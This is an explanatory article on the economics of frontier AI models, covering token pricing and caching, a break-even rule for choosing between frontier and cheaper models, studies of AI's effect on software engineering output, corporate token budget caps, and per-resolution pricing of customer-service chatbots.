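# What would justify the price of frontier AI models: demand in coding and beyond

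## What a frontier model costs to use and when the price is worth paying

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other material on request, and the most capable ones on sale at a given time are called frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States build them, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are some months behind. Frontier models cost far more to use than older or smaller models, and software teams account for most business spending on them. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Evans attributed the shortage of computing capacity in the first half of 2026 to a sudden surge in demand from software development. Whether other work can justify frontier prices depends on what a task costs on each kind of model and how much better the expensive model does it.

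Individuals usually pay a monthly subscription to use a model through an app. Businesses that build a model into their own software pay by use, either to the developer or to a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, so any company with suitable chips can run the model and sell access to it. Demirer found some open models on sale from more than 20 of these "inference providers" in 2025.

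Competition of that kind should push the price down towards the cost of running the model, but it doesn't always. Willison (2026) noted in July that seven providers were offering Moonshot's Kimi K3, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. K3's licence requires larger resellers to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. DeepSeek, by contrast, releases its V4.1-Flash model under the permissive MIT licence.

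### How sellers bill

Sellers meter use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, so a million tokens come to some 750,000 words. OpenAI adds up a customer's bill from three kinds of token, each at its own rate, and its competitors do much the same:

- Input tokens are everything the customer sends: instructions, documents, the conversation so far.
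- Output tokens are everything the model writes. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* puts that reasoning at the output rate too, whether or not anyone reads it.
- Cached input tokens are text that the seller's computers processed for a recent request. The seller keeps the intermediate results, skips most of the computation the second time and charges a small fraction of the input price.

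Some providers also charge for putting text into the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store it for five minutes and twice the price for an hour.

The table below shows list prices in dollars per million tokens in autumn 2026. Prices for closed models come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the Anthropic and Google Cloud price lists already mentioned, except GPT-6 Luna's, which comes from an earlier OpenAI list. Kimi K3's price is from mid-2026 and comes from The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. DeepSeek's comes from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

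| Model | Seller | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
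| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight), off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

OpenAI's best model costs four times as much per token as its middle one and 80 times as much as its cheapest. Open weights don't guarantee a low price, since Kimi K3 costs more than the middle models of all three American companies. DeepSeek's model is cheap, with an output price about 1/67 of Astra's, or 1/33 during peak hours, when DeepSeek doubles its rates.

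Few large customers pay exactly these amounts. Anthropic takes half off for work that can wait, and Moonshot charges 60% of its standard price for such work, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*. A faster version of Fable 5.2 costs double. Temporary promotions also change prices, and Gemini 4 Carbon cost half its present price until the end of November. The effective price is what a buyer pays on average after caching, discounts and choice of model.

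The best public evidence on effective prices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers reach dozens of developers' models through one connection. Its report *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens. By late November, open-weight models handled 78% of the weekly tokens there, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending, so the average closed-model token cost roughly ten times as much as the average open-weight one. These figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so closed models' share of the whole market may well be higher.

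### Why agents use so many tokens

Someone chatting with a model sends a question and gets an answer. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps: it opens a file, runs a program, looks at the result and decides what to do next. The model retains nothing between one request and the next, so at each step the software around it has to send the earlier instructions, files and results again. In October 2026 the average agentic request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a human one. Agentic conversations ran to 112 turns on average and human ones to six. Input made up 99% of the agents' tokens. (OpenRouter sorts accounts by how they behave, so a person may be supervising some of the "agents".)

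Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, takes 100 steps, and adds 1,000 tokens to the record at each step, 300 of which it writes itself. It writes only 30,000 tokens of output in total. But because each request includes everything before it, the 100 requests together carry 6.95 million input tokens, even though only 119,000 of those tokens are new. Doubling the steps to 200 more than triples the total input, to 23.9 million tokens.

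Caching makes this affordable. Without it, the 100-step job would cost about $57 on GPT-6.2 Astra. With perfect caching, it would cost about $5.10, including OpenAI's charge of $10 per million tokens written to the cache. More than half of the $5.10 is for rereading cached tokens. The same number of tokens would cost about six cents on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at off-peak rates. Across OpenRouter, the average output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token, and a fresh input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one. DeepSeek (2026) designed its new model partly to address this problem, and the model's cache needs a quarter of the fast memory that the previous generation used.

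Agents pay less per token than people do but more per request. In the week of November 9, agentic accounts on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens, while human accounts paid $0.41. At October's request sizes, an agent's request costs about one cent and a person's about a seventh of a cent. An agent also makes many more requests before it finishes.

### What the seller has to cover

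Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, occupies chips and uses electricity, so its cost grows with use. The cost also depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one, which is a large part of why DeepSeek can sell it so cheaply.

Developers pay for training before the first sale, and the amount doesn't depend on how many customers they get. In economists' terms, which Evans applies to AI companies, training is a fixed cost and inference is a marginal cost. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, before training and other fixed costs. Evans cites widespread reports of gross margins of 40–50% on inference, which would mean that sellers spend 50 to 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. The remainder has to pay for training,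 and whether it is enough depends on the sellers' accounts as a whole.

A seller can't charge less than the cost of inference for long, or more than the buyer's willingness to pay, which is the most a buyer would pay before doing without the product or choosing another. Evans places the price of a token between those limits and says that nobody yet knows where either will settle. For a frontier model, the upper limit usually depends on the other products a buyer could choose.

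### The buyer's rule

The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished task, which is what buyers want. In mid-2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the average cost of a task on its Intelligence Index, a collection of standard tests. Kimi K3 averaged $0.94, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro $0.04, The Decoder reported. Sol's output tokens cost twice as much as K3's at the time, so K3 evidently used many more of them. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI argues that its most expensive model can lower the cost of a task because it needs fewer tokens and fewer retries. That is possible, and a buyer can check by running that model and a cheaper one on a sample of its own work.

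Once the buyer has those costs, the comparison takes a few lines of algebra. Let *V* be what a task is worth to the buyer when the model does it correctly. The frontier model succeeds with probability *q*F and costs *c*F per attempt; the best cheaper model succeeds with probability *q*C and costs *c*C. Someone has to check the result, at a cost of *k* whichever model did the work. Suppose for now that a failure is worth nothing and does no harm. Then the expected gain from one attempt is:

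- with the frontier model, *q*F × *V* − *c*F − *k*
- with the cheaper model, *q*C × *V* − *c*C − *k*

The checking cost is the same in both lines and drops out when one is subtracted from the other. The frontier model is the better buy when

(*q*F − *q*C) × *V* > *c*F − *c*C

The right-hand side is the frontier premium, the extra cost of doing the task with the frontier model. The left-hand side is what the extra successes are worth. Dividing through gives the break-even value of a task:

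*V* = (*c*F − *c*C) / (*q*F − *q*C)

The expected value of the frontier model's work, *q*F × *V*, must also exceed *c*F + *k*, the cost of the model plus the cost of checking. Otherwise, using it would lose money even if it beat the cheaper model.

In an invented example, an attempt costs $5.50 on the frontier model and $0.50 on the cheaper one, and the models succeed 70% and 60% of the time. The premium is $5 and the difference in success rate is 10 percentage points, so the break-even value is $5 / 0.10 = $50. A buyer with a $30 task should use the cheaper model, and a buyer with a $200 task should use the frontier one. The second condition can still rule out both models. If an expert has to spend $40 checking each result, a $60 task meets the first condition, but using the frontier model costs $45.50 for an expected return of $42. The buyer would be better off giving the task to a person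 or not doing it.

The rule also gives the most a buyer should pay for the frontier attempt. If the cheaper model is worth using at all, that maximum is *c*C + (*q*F − *q*C) × *V*, which is $20.50 for the $200 task. The formula multiplies the task's value by the gap between the models, so if the cheaper model improves enough to halve the gap, the maximum falls to $10.50, even though the task and the frontier model are unchanged.

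Lower prices make frontier models worth using for more tasks. If the frontier attempt cost $2.75 instead of $5.50, the break-even value would fall from $50 to $22.50. The seller's extra business would depend on how many tasks are worth between $22.50 and $50. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one. In this example, the seller's revenue grows only if halving the price more than doubles the number of attempts sold.

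### Costly errors and costly checks

Failures often cause losses. A wrong figure in a contract or a faulty change to a payment system can cost far more than the task was worth. If each undetected failure causes a loss *L*, an extra success earns *V* and avoids *L*, so the frontier model is the better choice when (*q*F − *q*C) × (*V* + *L*) exceeds the premium. With a loss of $200 per failure, the frontier model in the invented example is the better choice for every task, however small.

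But the same losses can make both models not worth using. If the frontier model succeeds 70% of the time and the cheaper model 60%, the frontier model now pays off only on tasks worth at least $94, and the cheaper model only on tasks worth at least $134. For tasks between those values, the buyer would either pay for the frontier model or use no model. Such cases are attractive to the frontier model's seller, because the cheaper model's price no longer limits what the seller can charge.

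Checking also changes the comparison when the buyer tries again after each failure. The financial data company PitchBook calculates the cost of a completed task by multiplying the token cost of an attempt by the expected number of attempts, which is 1/*q* for a model that succeeds with probability *q*. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) concludes that a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries is not cheaper. On token costs alone that is wrong, because three tries at a quarter of the price cost three quarters as much. It can be right once checking is included, because the buyer has to inspect three results. The cost of a completed task is then (*c* + *k*)/*q*, where *c* is the token cost of an attempt and *k* is the cost of checking it. In the invented example, if checks are free, a success costs $0.83 on the cheaper model and $7.86 on the frontier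 one. The two cost the same when a check costs $29.50, perhaps half an hour of a skilled person's time, and above that the frontier model is cheaper, whatever the task is worth.

PitchBook's other point is sounder. The 1/*p* formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. Retries then help less than the formula implies, so the formula makes the cheaper model look better than it is.

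When checks are cheap and reliable, a third option is to try the cheaper model first and pass only its failures to the frontier model. If the check costs almost nothing, this costs $0.50 for every task plus $5.50 for the 40% that fail, or $2.70 on average. If the frontier model can do everything the cheaper one can, the buyer gets at least the frontier model's 70% success rate for about half the money. This is easy when an automatic test can check the work, but not when the work is a legal opinion that only another lawyer can assess.

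### Valuable work that a cheaper model can do

The best customers for a frontier model have valuable work that cheaper models often get wrong. High value alone does not justify the price. Suppose a task is worth $1,000, and the frontier model succeeds on 95.1% of attempts while the cheaper one succeeds on 95%. The extra successes are worth $1 per attempt, so a $5 premium is a waste of money. The same premium is justified on a $60 task if the frontier model's success rate is ten percentage points higher, because the extra successes are then worth $6 per attempt.

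Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, and use Fable 5.2, at twice the list price, for the hardest technical problems. In the company's published test results, Fable's lead over Opus depends heavily on the type of work. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software, Fable scores 89.3% and Opus 87.2%. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, Fable scores 41.3% and Opus 21.3%.

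The 100-step agent described earlier would cost about $3.76 on Fable and $2.56 on Opus, if both used the same number of tokens and Anthropic's usual charge for cache writes applied. The bills differ by less than the list prices because cached input costs the same on both models. If Fable's lead in success rate matched its lead on OSWorld, the $1.20 premium would break even when a completed task was worth about $57. With a lead like the one on the Remote Labor Index, it would break even at $6. Test scores only roughly indicate how well a model will do a buyer's own work, and they shift with every release. The more expensive model also doesn't always score higher. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%, at half the list price for fresh input and output.

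## Software engineering, the use that pays most

Software teams buy more AI than any other department, but estimates of coding's share of business spending on AI run from about a fifth to nearly three quarters. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes.

### How much of the spending is coding

The higher estimate comes from Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for other businesses. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending in October 2026 that Ramp can assign to a department. Ramp's AI data cover more than 70,000 American businesses, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026). The 72% is based on which team bought the AI rather than how it was used. If engineers buy tokens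 to run a chatbot inside their company's product, the purchase may well count as engineering even though the tokens aren't used to write code.

The lower estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts spending on coding products at $34.0 billion, or 19% of the $177 billion that businesses spend on using AI. These are annual rates as of September, as THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) points out, so businesses had not yet paid that much in 2026. Menlo combined its own model of the market with a survey of roughly 400 American executives, who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026).

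Menlo's $34.0 billion for coding is 44% of a $77.3 billion market for finished applications. General chatbots for office staff account for another $25.0 billion of that market, and some engineers presumably use them. The remaining $99.5 billion of Menlo's total lies outside the application market. Menlo reports companies' direct purchases of model access separately from applications, and some of those purchases must pay for coding too. But they can't explain the whole gap between Menlo's and Ramp's figures, because coding would have to account for 94% of everything outside the application market to reach 72% of Menlo's total.

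Sorting Menlo's figures by department brings the two estimates closer. SaaStr lists Menlo's estimates for products aimed at a single department: $2.7 billion for customer success, $1.6 billion for IT, $1.4 billion for sales, $1.2 billion for marketing and $0.9 billion for human resources. Coding is 81% of the combined total for coding and those five departments. The samples also differ, since Ramp's biggest AI spenders are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, while Menlo surveyed executives at enterprises. Coding is the largest single use on either measure. In Menlo's figures, it would be a majority of all business spending only if it also accounted for more than half of the $99.5 billion.

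Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue grew fastest after their coding agents improved. Anthropic's annual revenue rate went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and OpenAI's went from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). One explanation they consider is that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in which case the growth could soon slow. Menlo estimates that revenue from the two companies' coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, grew from about $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. That is 23% of their combined revenue of $105 billion, and it excludes tokens sold to makers of other coding tools. Growth has since slowed among Ramp's customers, whose spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at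 OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October.

### Why coding can bear high prices

Software engineers in the United States earn about $16,000 a month on average, according to Huxiu, or roughly $100 an hour for a 160-hour month. At that rate, spending $20 on a model for a job breaks even if it saves an engineer 12 minutes.

The work is also in a form a language model can use. Programmers keep code in plain text files and discuss changes in writing. A version-control system records each set of changes as a "commit", and programmers can reverse any commit (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*). They can therefore undo an error before it does damage, provided someone notices it in time. An agent needs no special equipment because it can open the same files and run the same programs as a person.

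Menlo says coding leads because it gives agents an environment they can act in, workflows they can learn and results they can verify. An agent can write a function, run the tests, read the error message and try again before anyone looks at the result. Marketing departments have no such tests for whether a slogan is good.

Coding tasks can also run to hundreds of steps, so a single engineer can use far more tokens than someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day. Engineers can also start using a tool without waiting for a consultant to install it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, 31% of large enterprises were already scaling up their use of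 coding agents.

### A pull request under the buyer's rule

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the main code. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer used $856 of Claude Code tokens in April 2026 and submitted 44.3 pull requests, or about $19 per pull request.

Suppose a frontier model costs $20 to fix a bug that would take an engineer two hours, so a correct fix is worth $200. A cheaper model costs $5. Assume invented success rates of 80% for the frontier model and 65% for the cheaper one. Reviewing either result takes half an hour, or $50. Under the buyer's rule, dividing the $15 premium by the 15-percentage-point gap in success rates gives a break-even value of $100 per correct fix. At $200, the company's expected gain is $90 with the frontier model and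 $75 with the cheaper one. If the gap fell below 7.5 points, the cheaper model would be the better choice.

The company could also start with the cheaper model and pass only its failures to the frontier model. If automatic tests catch every failure at no cost, this averages $12 per bug, against $20 for going straight to the frontier model. If an engineer has to read the code to find out whether it works, going straight to the frontier model costs less, at $70 per bug including review, against $79.50 for starting with the cheaper model, because 35% of the bugs then need two reviews. Both calculations assume that the frontier model can fix everything the cheaper one can. With these prices and success rates, starting with the frontier model saves money once a review takes more than about 14 minutes. A company with excellent tests therefore has less reason to pay the premium than one whose senior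 engineers have to read everything.

The calculation also assumes that two saved hours are worth two hours' pay. That is true only if the engineer spends them on something equally valuable, or if the company needs fewer engineers.

### What the studies measured

He and colleagues followed a company that sells software to other businesses from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company set no limit on tokens. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3.

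Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and removed trends that affected everyone by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months as a comparison. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. The full doubling also includes a rise in early 2026 that reached all developers at once and may or may not have come from AI. The researchers put the true effect between about 1.5 and 2.09, and treat the company as a favourable case rather than a typical one.

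The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting up the work would have made it smaller. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although that measure would miss many kinds of defect.

Reviewing was harder to speed up. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled the gap, checking about 84% of pull requests by the end.

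Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work further, from code to published software. They combined public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. The sample had more than 100,000 developers. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who might be using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. (A release is a packaged version of a program that others can install.)

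Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose, especially on Apple's store and Chrome's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not yet found them, and the researchers could not tell which.

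Neither study assigned AI to developers at random. In most of the randomised trials that He and colleagues review, developers finished their tasks between 21% and 56% faster with AI. In a more recent trial, which used tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. These results may be compatible, because the slower developers were working on mature code, where AI may help less. At He's company, AI raised output by an estimated 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. All of these trials tested tools from before Opus 4.5, so they are weak evidence of what the agents of late 2026 are worth.

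Estimates for the profession as a whole have been much smaller. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 GitHub developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. They published their data in January 2026, before most of the growth in coding agents.

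### What extra code is worth

How much a company is willing to pay depends on which of these measures is closest to what it wants. The table below applies each percentage to the average engineer's monthly pay of $16,000, assuming that additional output is worth as much as existing output.

| Measure of output | Increase with AI | Implied value per engineer per month |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 180% | $28,800 |
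| Pull requests (He and colleagues, main estimate) | 46% | $7,360 |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 30% | $4,800 |
| Code contributions (Daniotti and colleagues) | 3.6% | $576 |

The first figure is implausible, because no company would pay nearly twice an engineer's salary for more commits. The assumption is also generous, since most companies do their most valuable work first. Even so, a 30% increase in useful releases would easily justify the $856 a month that He's company spent. If nobody used the extra releases, which seems possible from the app store data, the spending would be hard to justify. The median bill among the top 1% of Ramp's customers is $10,200 per employee per month. If every employee were an engineer on average pay, the tools would need to raise output by 64% to cover that.

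App stores are a poor guide to business software, however, and Demirer and colleagues did not cover the programs that companies write for their own use. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves. A company that does this saves a licence fee without publishing a release. Much engineering work, such as making a payment system more reliable, also has no effect on the number of products.

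Demirer and colleagues think human work after the coding stage holds back releases. They estimate how strongly using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another in production. Their estimate is 0.25, which means more code mostly can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. It largely could if the elasticity were above one.

A simplified version shows what that implies. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that turns it into a finished product, with equal weight on each and both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

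(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by ten raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited supply would not raise it much further. The equal weights are an assumption, and the researchers' own model has several stages, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact weights. A company gains a lot from its first batch of AI-written code but little from the next, unless it also reviews and releases software faster.

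People still direct most business use of AI, so their time limits how many tokens a company can use well. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds from Ramp's records that business token use is steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, as card spending does. Agents that worked around the clock would spread their use more evenly.

The cost of additional output at He's company has already risen. From July 2025 to April 2026, Claude Code spending per developer grew about twentyfold while pull requests grew by a factor of 1.7. Each additional pull request therefore used roughly $45 in tokens, which is still less than half an hour of an engineer's pay but leaves out the time colleagues spend on reviews. Sellers can respond by offering models that also review pull requests. If companies trust those reviews, the shortage of reviewers becomes another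 reason to buy tokens.

All of these studies compare AI with no AI, but the frontier premium depends on how much better the best model is than the next best, and there is little evidence on that. He et al. checked whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each of three major Anthropic releases, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found no clear additional gain after any of them. The test was weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and it could not detect improvements that helped everyone at once. Still, a company that wants to justify an upgrade would have to look for the benefit in its own work.

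### Budget caps and cheaper models

Early in 2026, some technology companies treated heavy AI use as a sign of a good employee. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked its staff by how many tokens they used and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. At one company, one employee used more than $150,000 worth of tokens in a month.

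SaaStr reports from Menlo's survey that the average enterprise spent about 2.5 times what it had planned for AI, though the median spent only 1.2 times its plan. More than half of the additional money came from new budgets. Labour budgets and a mix of others supplied only about 23%, so most companies had not paid for AI by cutting wages and needed to see a return in extra output.

Uber was among the first to set a limit, capping token spending at $1,500 per employee per month in June after one of its executives said that AI was not producing clear productivity gains for its cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta and AT&T were also limiting staff use by mid-June and that Amazon had dropped its ranking. Microsoft had set its own limits by early August, according to *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026).

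*Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reports that the consulting firm set this monthly amount in October, when some employees had been spending as much as $1,000. Accenture disputes that it is a firm limit. According to *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), the leaked memo provides $29 per person from central funds and lets staff charge more to a project's budget with approval, so a manager has to decide whether each project is worth the tokens.

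A cap like Uber's may cut some of the most valuable use, because it mainly affects the heaviest users. The cap is about 9% of an average engineer's pay and well above the $856 average at He's company. At that company, the heaviest-using quarter of adopters roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. AI use may not explain all of these gains, since productive engineers may use more AI. But a company that wants to cut waste would do better to look at what each engineer gets from the money. Cognition, the startup behind the coding agent Devin, is working on this, according to The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*.

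The Information also reports that large companies are switching to smaller models and using "routers", programs that send only the hardest requests to the most expensive model. Unlike the cheaper-model-first approach, routing requires predicting which jobs are hard before any model has tried them. If the prediction is wrong, the company either pays for a more expensive model than it needed or gets a failed attempt from a cheaper one. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026), Kharazian named competition from cheaper models as one of the forces pushing business AI spending down.

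So far the routers have not reduced the most expensive models' share of spending. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra together accounted for 69.5% of spending among Ramp's customers in October, up from 67.7%. But engineering teams' spending was below its summer peak, even though their usage was still rising.

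## Customer service

Support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, up from 0.8% in June. If other departments' spending had stayed level, support spending would have grown about nineteenfold. Kharazian credits support teams with much of the modest growth in business AI spending since the summer and says they are "possibly" running customer service chatbots. A few large customers could explain much of the jump, because 1% of businesses in Ramp's data supply 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic.

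Kharazian doubts that customer support alone can help those two companies much, since chatbots can probably run on fast, cheap models. How much it helps depends on what a solved case is worth and how much of that money goes to the model's developer.

### Paying for a resolved case

A company can buy tokens and build its own support chatbot, or it can buy a finished one. Several vendors of finished chatbots charge by the case rather than by the token. Fin, which was called Intercom until May 2026, sells a chatbot of the same name that answers customers by chat, email and phone. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk* lists a price of $0.99 per "outcome". Its competitor Zendesk charges $1.50 per resolution with an advance commitment and $2.00 without one, according to Kira's *Zendesk AI agents*. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists several pricing schemes for the company's own chatbots.

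| Product | Price | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | A case in which the customer asks for no more help, or in which Fin finishes an agreed procedure and hands over to a person |
| Zendesk AI agents | $1.50–$2.00 | A case that ends without a human agent |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | A resolved case |
| Salesforce Agentforce, by conversation | $2.00 | Any conversation |
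| Salesforce Agentforce, by action | $0.10 | Each step, such as looking up an order |

Salesforce began with the flat $2 price and says it added the price per action because simple and complicated requests cost the same under the flat price. In its example, answering a customer who asks where an order is takes two actions and costs $0.20. Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion and completed the deal in September.

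Charging by the resolved case moves the risk of failure to the vendor, but some cases counted as resolved haven't been solved. Fin counts a case as resolved if the customer stops asking, and some customers stop because they have given up. If one in five resolved cases ended this way, the price per solved problem would be $1.24. eesel AI's *Understanding Zendesk AI pricing* says Zendesk uses a second language model to confirm that the reply solved the issue. This should catch some of these cases.

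### Where the money from one case goes

Estimates of the cost of a human-handled case vary widely. In *The Customer Service Revolution*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Fin's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, put his own company's cost at $26, including salaries, benefits and offices. He said other companies report costs as low as $5, and that those reporting less than that have probably miscalculated. McCabe has an interest in high estimates. The research firm Gartner (2026) implies that many offshore agents who serve consumers cost less than $3 per case. If a human-handled case costs $5, a Fin customer saves about $4 each time the chatbot replaces a person. If it costs $3, a Zendesk customer on the $2.00 rate saves only $1.

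The token costs in the table are estimates for a hypothetical case that uses 48,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. That total is five times the maximum that one of Salesforce's $0.10 actions covers, according to *Agentforce Credits Guide* (2026). The vendor also pays for the tokens used in cases that the chatbot fails to resolve. Tommy Bettles, a finance executive at Fin, told Chargebee that Fin resolves a percentage in the high 60s, so the estimates use 67%. They also use the list prices given earlier and ignore caching, which would lower the bills.

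| Model | Token cost per case | Token cost per resolved case | Share of Fin's $0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.46 | $0.69 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.23 | $0.35 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.12 | $0.17 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.008 | $0.013 | 1.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.006 | $0.009 | 0.9% |

With the most expensive models, Fin would have 30 cents left to pay for its engineers, sales staff and everything else, compared with 98 cents with GPT-6 Luna.

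Fin's profit per resolution depends heavily on its resolution rate, as its early figures show. Before the launch in 2023, McCabe expected each resolution to cost $1.21, but he charged $0.99. The resolution rate was then about 35%. If the $1.21 assumed that rate, each conversation cost 42 cents, whether or not it was resolved. At a 67% rate, the same cost per conversation would come to 63 cents per resolution, turning a loss of 22 cents into a profit of 36 cents even if token prices didn't fall. McCabe says Fin later reached the gross margins of an ordinary software company. If that means 75%, Fin's total cost of serving a resolved case is about 25 cents, so its model suppliers can't receive more than that.

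They now get less. In March 2026, Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* announced that nearly all of its English chats and emails had moved from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to its own model, Apex. VentureBeat reported that Fin made Apex by further training an existing model on years of support conversations. Fin was resolving almost 2 million cases a week, or about 104 million a year. At the 17 cents in the table, answering them on Sonnet 5.5 would bring Anthropic about $18 million a year. Anthropic gets nothing for the main answer when Fin uses Apex, though Fin still uses Claude elsewhere in the product and its engineers use Claude Code.

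Model companies receive small sums even from vendors that use their models. Menlo estimated customer success products at $2.7 billion a year. If 17% of that went to model companies, they would receive about $460 million, less than half a percent of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that buy tokens directly and build their own chatbots would add to this, and their spending may explain part of the rise in Ramp's data.

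### What AI has done to support work

The best-known study of AI in customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), examined software that helps human agents rather than replacing them. It followed 5,172 agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced agents gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse service.

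A 15% gain lowers the labour cost of a $5 case by 65 cents, about a sixth of what a company saves when Fin resolves the case alone. The gain would still easily pay for Fin's assistant for human agents, which costs $35 a month per person, because it covers that price for any agent who costs more than about $230 a month.

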